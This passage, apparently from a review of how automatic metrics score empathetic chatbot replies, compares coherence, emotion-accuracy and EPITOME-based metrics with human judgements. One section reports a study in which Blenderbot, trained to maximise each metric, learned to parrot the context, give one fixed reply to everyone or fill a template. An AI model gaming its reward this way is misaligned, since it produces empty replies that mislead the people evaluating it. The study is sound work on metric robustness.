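| "You so nearly saw her again. What was she like?" | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The question about prices is cold, but it scores as high as the last reply because hardly anyone would ask it in another conversation. The classifier only has to distinguish replies to this message from replies to other messages, which can be as easy with a cold reply as with a warm one. The condolence scores lower because it suits almost any sad story. Mehri and Eskenazi expected a reply that fits every context equally well to score about 0.5, which they saw as a way to rank dull replies below specific ones.

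Fitting the context is therefore different from responding to the person. *OneEmo* (2026), a paper on a model for emotional tasks, uses one scale from 1 to 5 for empathy and another for coherence. Its scoring instructions give "I'm sorry to hear that" as an example of a 2 for empathy. The same reply could score higher on coherence, which covers relevance and logical flow.

Other researchers train their metrics on different wrong replies. For MAUDE, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, added replies with shuffled, missing or repeated words. For ATT, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, combined a classifier that separates true replies from random ones with a classifier that separates human replies from machine ones. They feared that nonsense could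 fool such a metric, so they repeatedly trained a chatbot to fool it and added the chatbot's replies to the training data.

### Six metrics and their match with crowd ratings

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested MAUDE, ATT and four other metrics on three datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. Three of the four came from USR. The retrieval score is the classifier described above. The masked-word score measures how well a language model predicts each word of the reply when that word is hidden. The full USR score combines these two. The fourth, BlenderLM, scores replies with the language model inside the chatbot Blenderbot.

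The researchers first checked how well each metric matched human ratings of ordinary replies. For 100 contexts from each dataset, they collected the recorded human reply and replies from several chatbots. Three crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each reply from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). They did not rate empathy, so even a high correlation with their ratings would not show that a metric detects empathy.

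On the 600 replies from EmpatheticDialogues, the full USR score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the crowd ratings, and the retrieval score had one of 0.52. Both are respectable for single replies. MAUDE's correlation was only 0.09, compared with 0.36 on PersonaChat, the dataset its developers had trained it on. ATT showed the opposite pattern, with 0.39 on EmpatheticDialogues and −0.10 on PersonaChat.

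### Training a chatbot to maximise each score

Deriu and colleagues then used each metric as a reward. Blenderbot generated a reply to a context, the metric scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted Blenderbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each run had 7,500 updates. The researchers did ten runs for each metric and dataset and kept the one with the highest score.

With a sound metric, this process should have improved the chatbot. Instead, Blenderbot typically settled on one of three tricks: repeating the context ("parrot"), giving everyone the same reply ("fixed response"), or putting words from the context into a template ("pattern"). The table shows the results on EmpatheticDialogues. For the last column, the researchers used the context as the reply.

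| Metric | Correlation with crowd | Score of human replies | Score of the trick | Score of copied context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.52 | 0.891 | 0.994 (parrot) | 0.996 |
| USR masked-word | 0.45 | 0.384 | 0.912 (fixed) | 0.885 |
| USR full | 0.57 | 7.611 | 7.240 (pattern) | 9.617 |
| ATT | 0.39 | 0.120 | 0.731 (fixed) | 0.054 |
| MAUDE | 0.09 | 0.942 | 0.976 (fixed) | 0.935 |
| BlenderLM | 0.29 | 0.264 | 0.333 (fixed) | 0.358 |

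On every metric, at least one of the two strategies beat the human replies. The full USR score looks more robust than it was, because the 7.240 is the score of a template that the researchers extracted by hand, while the trained chatbot's own replies averaged 8.67.

Some of the high-scoring replies are absurd. When trained to maximise ATT, Blenderbot answered every speaker with "I know right? I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself." When trained to maximise MAUDE, it settled on "I wish I could go back in time and be a kid again", which scored 0.99 as a reply to a speaker who complained that their brother still didn't know the basics of programming. Another speaker said that a presentation at work had gone well and that being so prepared had given them confidence. The chatbot trained on the full USR score replied that it had not gained any confidence, said it was sorry to hear that, and asked what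 the speaker meant. This reply scored 9.07, above the human average of 7.61.

On the other two datasets, MAUDE's fixed reply included a question, such as "What kind of car did you get?" Sinha and colleagues' own results may explain why. MAUDE's scores correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of how inquisitive a chatbot was, but only at 0.11 with ratings of how well it listened.

The crowdworkers never rated the trick replies. Deriu and colleagues themselves judged the replies to be obviously poor, which is hard to dispute in most cases. The case against BlenderLM is weaker. Its fixed reply was "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" That would be a strange answer to someone who has just been promoted, but raters might well like it when the speaker is in distress.

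### Why the correlations gave no warning

A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which replies are tested. The EmpatheticDialogues replies came from six sources. Four received high average ratings from people, between 1.61 and 1.82, while two weak chatbots averaged 0.70 and 0.82. The retrieval score's averages correctly order all eight pairs that match a good source with a weak one. Of the other seven pairs, they order three correctly and three incorrectly, and one is a tie. Much of the 0.52 correlation may come from recognising bad chatbots. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) finds a similar problem in older benchmarks for dialogue metrics, which rely on weaker chatbots than those now in use.

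Copying probably works so well because of how the classifier was trained. A true reply often shares a topic or unusual words with the context, while a random reply seldom does. Shared words therefore help the classifier tell the two apart, and among ordinary replies they correlate with quality. A reply that copies the context shares more words with it than any real reply does, and training on random replies did not penalize copying.

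Copying worked against every metric except ATT. Gao and colleagues had tested for this and found that ATT distinguished a human reply from a repeated turn of the conversation 96.7% of the time. They had also trained it against dozens of rounds of attacks, but all of those attacks started from the same chatbot, and Blenderbot exposed a weakness that they had missed.

The amount of optimisation also matters. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended USR for choosing between versions of a chatbot during development and warned against using it to claim that one system beats another. A metric's flaws are unlikely to decide a choice among a few ordinary versions, but training a chatbot to maximise the metric over thousands of updates amounts to a search for those flaws. Sinha and colleagues had hoped that MAUDE could serve as a training reward, and Deriu and colleagues exposed its flaws by using it as one.

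Similar behaviour has since appeared without anyone trying to provoke it. Replies from *PEER* (2025), an emotional-support model trained with reinforcement learning, became more repetitive late in training. Its developers then lowered the reward for replies that resembled the model's other outputs or the conversation history, which would also penalise fixed responses and parroting.

### A coherence score against human choices in emotional support

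*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both a coherence score and pairwise preferences, which is rare. Its chatbot, SUPPORTER, is meant to comfort people and gradually lead them to a more positive mood. The coherence score is the output of a BERT classifier multiplied by a factor that depends on keywords. The classifier separates true from random replies in ESConv with 85% accuracy. The factor is 1 if all the keywords in the reply commonly follow keywords in the context, and falls to 0.37 if none do.

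For the human comparison, three crowdworkers acted out 100 negative situations in conversations with the chatbots and chose the better chatbot of each pair. The table shows SUPPORTER's results against two rivals and two reduced versions of itself, as percentages of all comparisons, including ties. SUPPORTER's coherence score was 0.681.

| Compared with | Its coherence score | SUPPORTER wins on coherence | SUPPORTER loses |
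|---|---|---|---|
| Bart-Joint | 0.723 | 45.4% | 43.8% |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 0.710 | 53.8% | 31.8% |
| SUPPORTER without emotion modules | 0.679 | 53.7% | 35.7% |
| SUPPORTER with random module choice | 0.657 | 55.1% | 32.4% |

The score clearly matches human judgements only in the last row. BlenderBot-Joint scored higher, but people found SUPPORTER more coherent. Removing the emotion modules barely changed the score, but people noticed a clear difference. They also judged SUPPORTER more supportive than BlenderBot-Joint, by 59.2% to 34.1%.

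Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single incoherent reply does little harm to a whole conversation. They also accept some loss of coherence to move someone away from negative topics. The keyword factor could exaggerate that loss, since a reply that introduces a hopeful new thought contains words that seldom follow those in the earlier conversation. However, the comparison is limited because the score applies to replies to recorded contexts, while the crowdworkers judged live conversations.

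### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Trained coherence scores are still in use. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) scores every reply in a conversation with a BERT-type model and takes the average. In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) object to scoring turns in isolation, because a reply can suit the latest message and still contradict something the chatbot said earlier. They instead record the facts and commitments in a conversation as a graph and check each new reply against it. This addresses contradictions and drifting topics, but a consistently cold chatbot could still score well.

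Coherence scores can also be so close to the maximum that they leave almost no room to distinguish a rigid reply from an attentive one. In a counselling conversation from *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), coherence rises to 0.99 at the second turn and stays there for most of the dialogue, although the assistant handles the conversation with some rigidity, according to the paper.

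In the broadest recent test, metrics correlated weakly with human ratings. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which metrics had to predict students' ratings of their own conversations with six chatbots. The students rated the 120 test conversations on ten qualities, including relevance and whether the chatbot seemed genuinely empathetic. The best entry was the organisers' own baseline, a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its scores correlated at 0.23 with the students' ratings of relevance and 0.06 with their ratings of empathy. The two competing teams' scores had slightly negative correlations with the empathy ratings. The rules excluded models with 13 billion parameters or more, so these results don't show what the strongest models can do.

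Two studies used an LLM judge to score coherence, with very different results. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a study of programming assistants, the judge put 84.3% of system pairs in the same order as people did, among pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. In *StoryMI* (2026), which covers generated therapy conversations, correlations between LLM and human scores were below 0.10 in absolute value for both coherence and empathy. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* defines coherence as logical progress towards solving the user's task, which is probably easier to check than whether a therapist's reply follows naturally from what the client said.

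Adversarial tests have also spread to other fields. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) built systems that exploit four metrics that score corrected sentences, and these systems outscore leading ones. The paper recommends combining several metrics and testing their robustness as well as their correlation with human judgements.

### Where coherence scores remain useful

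A coherence score can still detect replies about the wrong topic and distinguish a broken chatbot from a working one. It takes little computation, so developers can run it after every change to a chatbot, provided that nobody trains the chatbot on the score and someone reads a sample of the replies. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, similarly want automatic metrics to supplement human evaluation rather than replace it.

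There is much less evidence on whether people judge the reply with the higher coherence score to be the more empathetic one. Deriu and colleagues collected ratings of overall quality, Zhou and colleagues asked about supportiveness, and the students in the 2025 competition rated whole conversations one at a time. None of these studies compares coherence scores with pairwise empathy preferences on the same replies.

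The design of the human evaluation in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) suits such a comparison. Three annotators saw 100 pairs of replies and chose the better one separately for empathy, relevance to the situation and overall quality. Scoring the same pairs with a coherence classifier would show whether it matches people's choices on relevance, and how often people also find the more relevant reply more empathetic.

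## Emotion accuracy: the 32-emotion classifier on EmpatheticDialogues

A cold reply and a warm one can both fit the conversation, so a coherence score may not distinguish them. To measure how a chatbot handles emotion, many researchers report emotion accuracy, often based on the 32 labels in EmpatheticDialogues. But papers use the term for at least three measurements, and only one of them is computed from a reply to a speaker.

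### Three measurements with the same name

Some papers measure how often a model correctly identifies the speaker's emotion, choosing from 32 labels based on the conversation so far. This accuracy score doesn't measure the quality of the reply, so a chatbot could correctly label a message "devastated" and still give a dismissive answer.

In other papers, a separate classifier assigns an emotion to the chatbot's reply, and the reply counts as correct if that emotion matches the conversation's label. This makes the score depend on the reply, but it assumes that a good listener shows the same emotion as the speaker.

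In research on emotional writing, accuracy usually means success at conveying a requested emotion. For instance, researchers ask a model for a joyful text and check whether readers find it joyful. This doesn't test the model's choice of emotion, because the researchers make that choice, and often there is no speaker to respond to.

### What listeners do instead of repeating the emotion

Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, studied how listeners in EmpatheticDialogues respond. An expert labelled 521 sentences from listeners' messages in 160 conversations (20 for each of eight basic emotions). This produced 15 response intents, or things a listener does with a sentence. The most common were questioning (24.4%), acknowledging (22.5%), agreeing (9.6%) and consoling (7.9%). Encouraging and sympathising made up 5.4% each.

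They then trained a classifier on 41 labels (the 32 emotions, the eight most common intents and "neutral") and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier labelled most of the speakers' messages with an emotion and most of the listeners' messages with an intent. In their first reply, listeners were much more likely to answer sadness or anger with a question than with a similar or opposite emotion.

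The design may exaggerate this contrast. The classifier learned emotions from speakers' written descriptions and intents from listeners' messages, so it may partly have been distinguishing speakers from listeners. The hand-labelled sentences don't have this problem, and nearly half of them are questions or acknowledgements.

In one conversation labelled "afraid", the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the recorded listener ends with "I'm sorry to hear that. I wish I could help you figure it out". Nothing in that reply indicates fear rather than sadness, loneliness or shame, so a classifier given only the reply could not reliably predict the label.

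Matching the speaker's emotion can even be a bad sign. Another speaker describes being served a rotten cheeseburger at McDonald's, and the listener answers, "Oh gross, makes me never want McDonalds again." A classifier would probably detect the right emotion, disgust, in the reply. Welivita and Pu use the exchange to illustrate personal distress, in which listeners no longer separate the other person's emotion from their own.

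*Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe, 2023) uses a distinction from psychology that covers these cases. A parallel response has the same emotion as the other person's, such as joy at their joy, while a reactive response goes beyond matching, such as compassion for their fear. Checking the reply for the speaker's emotion label rewards only parallel responses. Some chatbots are also designed to give parallel responses. *MIME* (2020), for example, generates replies that mimic the speaker's emotion, with some allowance for whether it is positive or negative. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, instead has people rate how appropriate the reply's emotion is to the user's state, and its instructions specify that appropriateness is not just matching.

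### How a weak classifier shrinks a difference

Lee, Lim and Choi (2022), in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?*, used EMOACC, a metric that predicts the emotion label with a BERT classifier trained on EmpatheticDialogues. The classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing among the 32 labels. Its macro F1, which weights every emotion equally, was 0.39, so the 40% doesn't come from a few common labels. A second metric in the paper, INTENTACC, uses a classifier with nine intent labels, and that classifier was right 96% of the time.

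Even if a good reply did show the speaker's emotion, a classifier that is usually wrong would hide much of the difference between two chatbots. Let p be the true share of replies that convey the labelled emotion, a the classifier's accuracy and k the number of labels. If the classifier's errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, then:

measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The first term covers replies that convey the labelled emotion and that the classifier classifies correctly. The second covers replies that convey a different emotion but that the classifier misclassifies as the labelled one. Suppose one chatbot conveys the labelled emotion in 80% of its replies and another does so in 60%.

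| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Measured with 32 labels at 40% accuracy | 32.4% | 24.8% | 7.6 |
| Measured with 9 labels at 96% accuracy | 76.9% | 57.8% | 19.1 |

The weak classifier shrinks a 20-point gap between the chatbots to about 8 points. It still ranks them correctly on average, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Detecting the gap with the same confidence would take about seven times as many replies as with a perfect classifier.

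Real errors aren't spread evenly across the labels, because some labels are near-synonyms. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts ten of the 32 labels into four groups: fear and anxiety (afraid, anxious, terrified), anger (angry, furious), sadness and isolation (sad, devastated, lonely), and positive states (grateful, hopeful). A classifier that always found the right group and then guessed within it would be right 40% of the time on these ten labels. The 40% accuracy that Lee and colleagues report could therefore come from a classifier that is fairly good at recognising broad emotions. *Empath* (2026), a study of crisis counselling with 37 emotion labels, also attributes differences in accuracy between models to disagreements over near-synonyms.

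Scoring more replies doesn't correct uneven errors. If the classifier recognises joy well and nostalgia badly, it favours whichever chatbot does better in joyful conversations. The 40% figure also may not hold for chatbot replies. Listeners' messages contain fewer signs of a specific emotion than speakers' messages do, so a classifier tested mainly on speakers' messages would probably do worse on replies.

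### EMOACC and the human comparison

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with Blender, a much smaller chatbot they had trained on EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-3 received only a short prompt describing an empathetic assistant, plus either the speaker's last message or the whole conversation. For each of these two versions, three annotators compared 50 pairs of replies, with ties allowed, and also rated the replies for empathy on a four-point scale. The win and loss percentages below are shares of each version's 150 judgements, including ties.

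| System | EMOACC | INTENTACC | Empathy rating | Blender's rating on the same contexts | Wins against Blender | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 15.9% | 30.8% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3, last message | 16.8% | 22.1% | 3.07 | 2.78 | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3, whole conversation | 15.9% | 25.3% | 2.85 | 2.79 | 36.7% | 36.7% |

EMOACC appears to agree with the annotators, but the evidence is weak. The last-message version of GPT-3 scores highest, and the annotators also ranked it first. The whole-conversation version scores level with Blender, and the annotators were split evenly between those two. The first result depends on a gap of 0.9 points. If each of the 2,547 conversations in the test set supplied one reply, the gap would have a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could easily produce it. The tie is no stronger as evidence, because the paper reports an EMOACC for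 Blender only when Blender also saw just the last message.

The paper's other figures also suggest that 0.9 points is within the noise. For GPT-3 prompted with two example conversations, EMOACC is 16.1% in the main results and 18.2% in the appendix, apparently for the same setup. Lee and colleagues chose these examples to match the emotion label of the test conversation. With randomly chosen examples, EMOACC was lower in both places (13.9% and 15.2%). GPT-3 may simply have picked up emotional vocabulary from the matching examples, and nobody compared the two sets of replies by hand.

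The human preferences are uncertain too. In the last-message condition, annotators preferred GPT-3 by 70 judgements to 48, with 32 ties. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.26.

INTENTACC has a far more accurate classifier but gives the opposite result, with Blender scoring 8.7 points higher than the version of GPT-3 that people preferred to it. This is probably because the metric checks whether a reply has the same intent as the recorded one. Blender learned from thousands of recorded replies, so it asks questions and offers sympathy at about the moments when a crowdworker would. A person may be just as happy with an acknowledgement where the recorded listener asked a question, but INTENTACC counts it as a mismatch, much as BLEU penalises a good reply for using different words.

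The 96% may also overstate the classifier's ability. Welivita and Pu had only 521 sentences labelled by hand, so they gathered more training examples by searching the dataset for telltale phrases, such as "sorry to hear" for sympathising or "me too" for agreeing. A classifier trained and tested on such examples can score well by recognising those phrases. Welivita and Pu warn that this method could make a model less robust, and that a sentence's intent can change with context.

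Research on synthetic speech has found a similar problem. *The False Resonance* tested models that represent the emotion in a voice as a vector, and found that these vectors classify emotions accurately but are unsuitable for judging how similar two recordings are in emotion.

Lee and colleagues correlated their human ratings only with the EPITOME scores and DIFF-EPITOME, their own variant of those scores, and not with EMOACC.

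### Recognising the speaker's emotion

The 2023 ChatGPT study by Qian and colleagues reports emotion recognition accuracy for only three of the chatbots that also received human ratings: KEMP (36.57% accuracy, 2.83 for empathy), CEM (37.81%, 3.08) and CASE (38.92%, 3.04). KEMP scored lowest on both measures, but CASE was more accurate than CEM and had a slightly lower empathy rating. Three systems provide hardly any evidence on whether accuracy and empathy ratings agree.

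BlenderBot and ChatGPT, which people rated much higher, have no accuracy score because they don't predict a label when writing a reply. Qian and colleagues did measure ChatGPT's accuracy with the two-stage prompt, which makes it guess the emotion first. It was right 39.18% of the time, 0.26 points more than CASE. Yet even without that prompt, annotators preferred ChatGPT's replies to CASE's in 92.7% of comparisons. ChatGPT's skill at guessing the dataset's labels therefore doesn't explain why annotators preferred its replies.

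*Affective Decoding for Empathetic Response Generation* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether training a model to recognise emotions improves its replies. The base model was a GPT-type language model trained further on EmpatheticDialogues. One variant was also trained to predict the conversation's emotion, and another received an emotion label at the start of the conversation. In affective decoding, the method the paper proposes, the label influences the choice of every word. A "dual" version learns separate representations of each emotion for speakers and listeners. The paper also tests MoEL, an older and much smaller chatbot.

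Two doctoral students in computer science compared the replies in 100 contexts for empathy, with ties allowed, and also rated the replies from 0 to 3. Lower perplexity is better.

| System | Perplexity | BLEU | Wins against base model | Losses | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.94 | 1.75 | – | – | 1.99 |
| MoEL | 38.19 | 2.84 | 12% | 48% | 1.63 |
| Second task | 14.95 | 1.49 | 25% | 28% | 1.85 |
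| Label at the start | 13.90 | 1.75 | 34% | 23% | 1.94 |
| Affective decoding | 14.04 | 1.69 | 39% | 13% | 2.18 |
| Dual affective decoding | 14.03 | 1.71 | 42% | 17% | 2.19 |
| Dual affective decoding and second task | 14.50 | 1.81 | 45% | 29% | 2.02 |

No system was clearly best on the automatic metrics. MoEL had the highest BLEU but the worst perplexity, and most of the other differences were tiny. But the students clearly preferred both versions of affective decoding without the second task to every other system. BLEU was misleading even among the larger models. Dual affective decoding had a higher BLEU with the second task than without it, but the students preferred the version without it, by 43% to 21%.

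Learning to predict the emotion thus made the replies worse in that comparison, but it made no significant difference to preferences in the base model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the two training goals compete, so that improving classification lowers the quality of the replies. They don't report how accurately any of the models predicted emotions, so the study can't show how preference changes with accuracy. It does show that training a model to recognize emotions doesn't reliably make its replies more empathetic.

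Affective decoding relied on an emotion classifier built with FastText, a simple text-classification tool. Welivita and Pu cite an accuracy of 43% for a FastText classifier on this dataset. If the labels supplied to the model were wrong that often, they still seem to have helped, since a near-synonym of the correct emotion may be good enough for writing a reply.

When Zeng and colleagues asked the students what had influenced them most, the students mentioned small errors that the automatic metrics don't detect. A chatbot might say "I'm happy for you" when the good news was about the speaker's sister, or "I hope you will be fine" about something long past. An emotion classifier would miss these errors too, because "I'm happy for you", for example, conveys joy whoever the news is about.

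The human results are not perfectly consistent either. The model with a label at the start beat the base model 34% to 23% but had a slightly lower empathy rating, even though the same two people made both judgements.

### Conveying an emotion on request

The strongest evidence for using emotion classifiers as metrics comes from emotional writing. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) compared 13 automatic metrics with human evaluations of texts by five language models. The best was an "emotion recognition score" from gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model prompted with one worked example. Its correlation with human judgements was above 0.99. The "emotion absolute score" used the same model but correlated negatively with human judgements.

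*From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) defines a metric with the same name, which is probably the one that Jafari and colleagues tested. A language model scores a sentence from 0 to 100 on each of six basic emotions, and the metric adds up the squares:

EAS = Σ (score / 100)²

The formula for the absolute score doesn't include the requested emotion. A text that conveys the requested emotion at 60 and no other gets 0.36, while a text that conveys two wrong emotions at 80 each gets 1.28. The score therefore measures how strong the emotions are, whereas people were presumably judging whether they were the right ones. The model could be equally good at reading emotions for both metrics, but only one metric uses those readings to measure something useful.

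A correlation of 0.99 almost certainly compares averages, such as those for each model, rather than single texts. In a companion paper, *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (2026), the same researchers had five people label the emotion in each of 1,385 generated texts. Agreement between the labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.38 and 0.45. If people disagreed that much in the metric study too, a metric would be unlikely to match their judgements of single texts so closely. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports a more typical figure for single responses. GPT-4o's scores for joy correlated at 0.74 with the average of two annotators' scores, which correlated at 0.88 with each other.

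The companion paper also shows that recognising an emotion and conveying it are partly separate abilities. Five language models removed the emotion from transcripts of online videos and then rewrote them to convey it again. Across the models, three scores that depend on recognising emotions correlated with one another at 0.95 on average, but only at 0.73 with success at conveying the requested emotion to people, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. People found the intended emotion in 53 of GPT-4.1's 60 texts meant to convey disappointment, but in only 32 of 68 meant to convey contentment. A quiet, positive tone is harder to identify than a strong emotion, and listeners often need that tone to reassure someone.

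Jafari and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for near-synonyms, which made the scores fairer but brought them closer together. On conveying emotions, the best and worst models were 0.13 apart when every error counted equally, and 0.03 apart when the penalty depended on how similar the two emotions were.

A chatbot in an empathetic conversation has to choose which emotion to show, and Schaaff and colleagues' study of an early version of ChatGPT shows how different this is from expressing a requested emotion. They first asked it to rewrite ten neutral sentences in six emotional tones. Human labels matched the requested emotion in 55 of the 60 rewrites, including all ten angry ones. They then gave it about 20,300 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues and used a classifier to label the emotions in its replies. The classifier labelled 18.1% of the replies to angry messages as angry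 and 57.6% as joyful.

The classifier agreed with human labels on only 78% of the rewritten sentences. It could assign only five emotions, so many of the "joyful" replies may just have been calm or encouraging. ChatGPT could write an angry sentence when asked, but it seldom answered anger with anger. A metric that rewards replies for matching the speaker's emotion would count most of its replies to anger as failures. Schaaff and colleagues did not ask people whether they would have preferred angry replies.

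## Empathy classifiers: EPITOME scores on chatbot replies

A listener can acknowledge someone's anger, ask about it or express concern without sounding angry. Empathy classifiers detect these responses, so they come closer than emotion classifiers to measuring what people mean by empathy. The most common ones are based on EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists and presented in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*.

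### Three mechanisms and a scale from 0 to 2

EPITOME divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms and scores each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations show understanding of what the other person feels or is going through. Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't mentioned. The examples below are replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

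| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that contains only advice or facts, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three, however useful it is.

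The training data consists of 10,143 post-reply pairs, 7,062 from the peer-support network TalkLife and 3,081 from mental health forums on Reddit. Eight freelancers were trained by phone and given feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts before labelling the pairs. Their average pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on empathy in face-to-face therapy.

Sharma and colleagues then trained one classifier for each mechanism. Each classifier links two copies of the language model RoBERTa, one for the post and one for the reply. On Reddit pairs held back from training, the classifiers matched the annotators' label 79% of the time for emotional reactions, 84% for interpretations and 93% for explorations. For explorations, a program that always answered 0 would already be right about 84% of the time, because that share of the Reddit replies contains none.

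Some evidence links the scores to how recipients react. The researchers ran the classifiers on 235,000 TalkLife interactions and found that strongly empathetic replies received 45% more likes from the original poster than replies without empathy. Posters were also 79% more likely to follow someone within a day of a reply that scored at least 1 in total. Strong explorations received 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, so the pattern differs between mechanisms. These are correlations, and people who write empathetic replies may differ in other ways too, but they are based on recipients' own reactions, which third-party ratings can only estimate.

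### A high score for a misplaced reply

Every reply in that dataset answers a post on a mental health platform. Lee and colleagues applied the classifiers to other conversations when they compared GPT-3 and Blender. In one, a speaker says that deepening their connection to God is the most important thing in their life. Blender answers, "I'm sorry to hear that. What is your connection to god?" The classifiers give this reply 2 for emotional reaction, 2 for exploration and 0 for interpretation. The recorded human reply, "I think that is a lovely thing", gets 0 on all three.

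Blender's condolence makes no sense here, but its wording is typical of a strong emotional reaction. "I'm sorry to hear that" nearly always fits on a mental health forum, so the classifier's training data probably included few examples where it was out of place. The data probably also included few replies to good news, which could explain why the classifier detected no warmth in the human reply.

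The classifiers also receive the speaker's message, but they seem to make little use of it. When Sharma and colleagues retrained them without the post, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points for any mechanism on either platform. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a simple model that compares a reply with a small set of empathetic examples, without using the message it answers. It did about as well as earlier systems on standard benchmarks. They also changed the context of some replies so that the same words took on a different meaning, and existing systems still labelled the replies empathetic.

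Stock phrases cause other errors, and chatbots use them often. Sharma and colleagues found that their model sometimes misclassified "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, and that offers such as "Do you want to talk?" caused errors in the exploration classifier. A chatbot that added a condolence and a question to every reply could score close to 4 out of 6 without understanding the user.

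### DIFF-EPITOME and the return of the reference reply

To fix this, Lee and colleagues proposed DIFF-EPITOME, which compares the chatbot's score with that of the recorded human reply:

diff(m) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (EPₘ(yᵢ) − EPₘ(ŷᵢ))²

Here m is one of the three mechanisms, N is the number of conversations, yᵢ is the recorded reply, ŷᵢ is the chatbot's reply, and EPₘ is the classifier's score from 0 to 2. A lower value means the chatbot's level of expressed empathy is closer to the recorded listener's. In the example about God, Blender gets the maximum penalty of 4 for both emotional reaction and exploration, and 0 for interpretation.

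The new metric penalises misplaced sympathy. It also accounts for timing, since the recorded listeners explore less as a conversation goes on, so a chatbot that keeps asking questions diverges from them. But it again depends on the reference reply. A chatbot that asks a thoughtful question when the crowdworker typed only "nice" gets the same penalty as one that ignores the speaker when the crowdworker asked about the speaker's feelings.

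The formula can also favour chatbots that do very little. If recorded listeners ask a strong question in 20% of their replies and none in the rest, a chatbot that never asks anything differs from them in 20% of cases and scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A chatbot that asks as often as the listeners, but at unrelated moments, differs in 32% of cases and gets a worse score of 1.28.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-3. Adding two example conversations with the same emotion label and a similar situation to its prompt improved its exploration difference from 1.26 to 1.00. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 learns from examples how to express empathy. However, its raw exploration score also fell from 0.50 to 0.31, so asking fewer questions could account for some of the improvement. No annotators compared the two sets of replies.

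They did compare GPT-3 without examples to Blender. The last column shows GPT-3's wins and losses on empathy, with ties making up the rest.

| System | Emotional reaction | Exploration | Interpretation | diff-ER | diff-EX | diff-IP | Against Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-3, last message | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.86 | 46.7% to 32.0% |
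| GPT-3, whole conversation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 36.7% to 36.7% |

Blender's raw scores add up to 1.60, against about 1.4 for either version of GPT-3. Annotators, however, preferred the last-message version of GPT-3 to Blender, and the whole-conversation version tied with Blender. Blender's lead in the raw scores comes entirely from emotional reactions. DIFF-EPITOME, on which lower scores are better, corrects that part, since both versions of GPT-3 have a lower diff-ER than Blender. But averaged over the three mechanisms, the last-message version scores worst (1.11, against 0.98 for Blender) and the whole-conversation version scores best (0.92).

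Lee and colleagues report that DIFF-EPITOME correlated better with their human ratings than the raw scores did. The emotional-reaction scores fit that conclusion, but the averages for whole systems don't. Each comparison used 50 contexts, and agreement among the three annotators was low, so the human results are too uncertain to show which measure correlates better.

### EmPO's larger human study

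Sotolar and colleagues used DIFF-EPITOME as their main empathy metric when they trained Zephyr-7B on EmpatheticDialogues. They first trained the model to imitate the recorded replies, then to prefer each recorded reply to a random one from a conversation with the opposite emotion label, such as "joyful" for a "sad" conversation.

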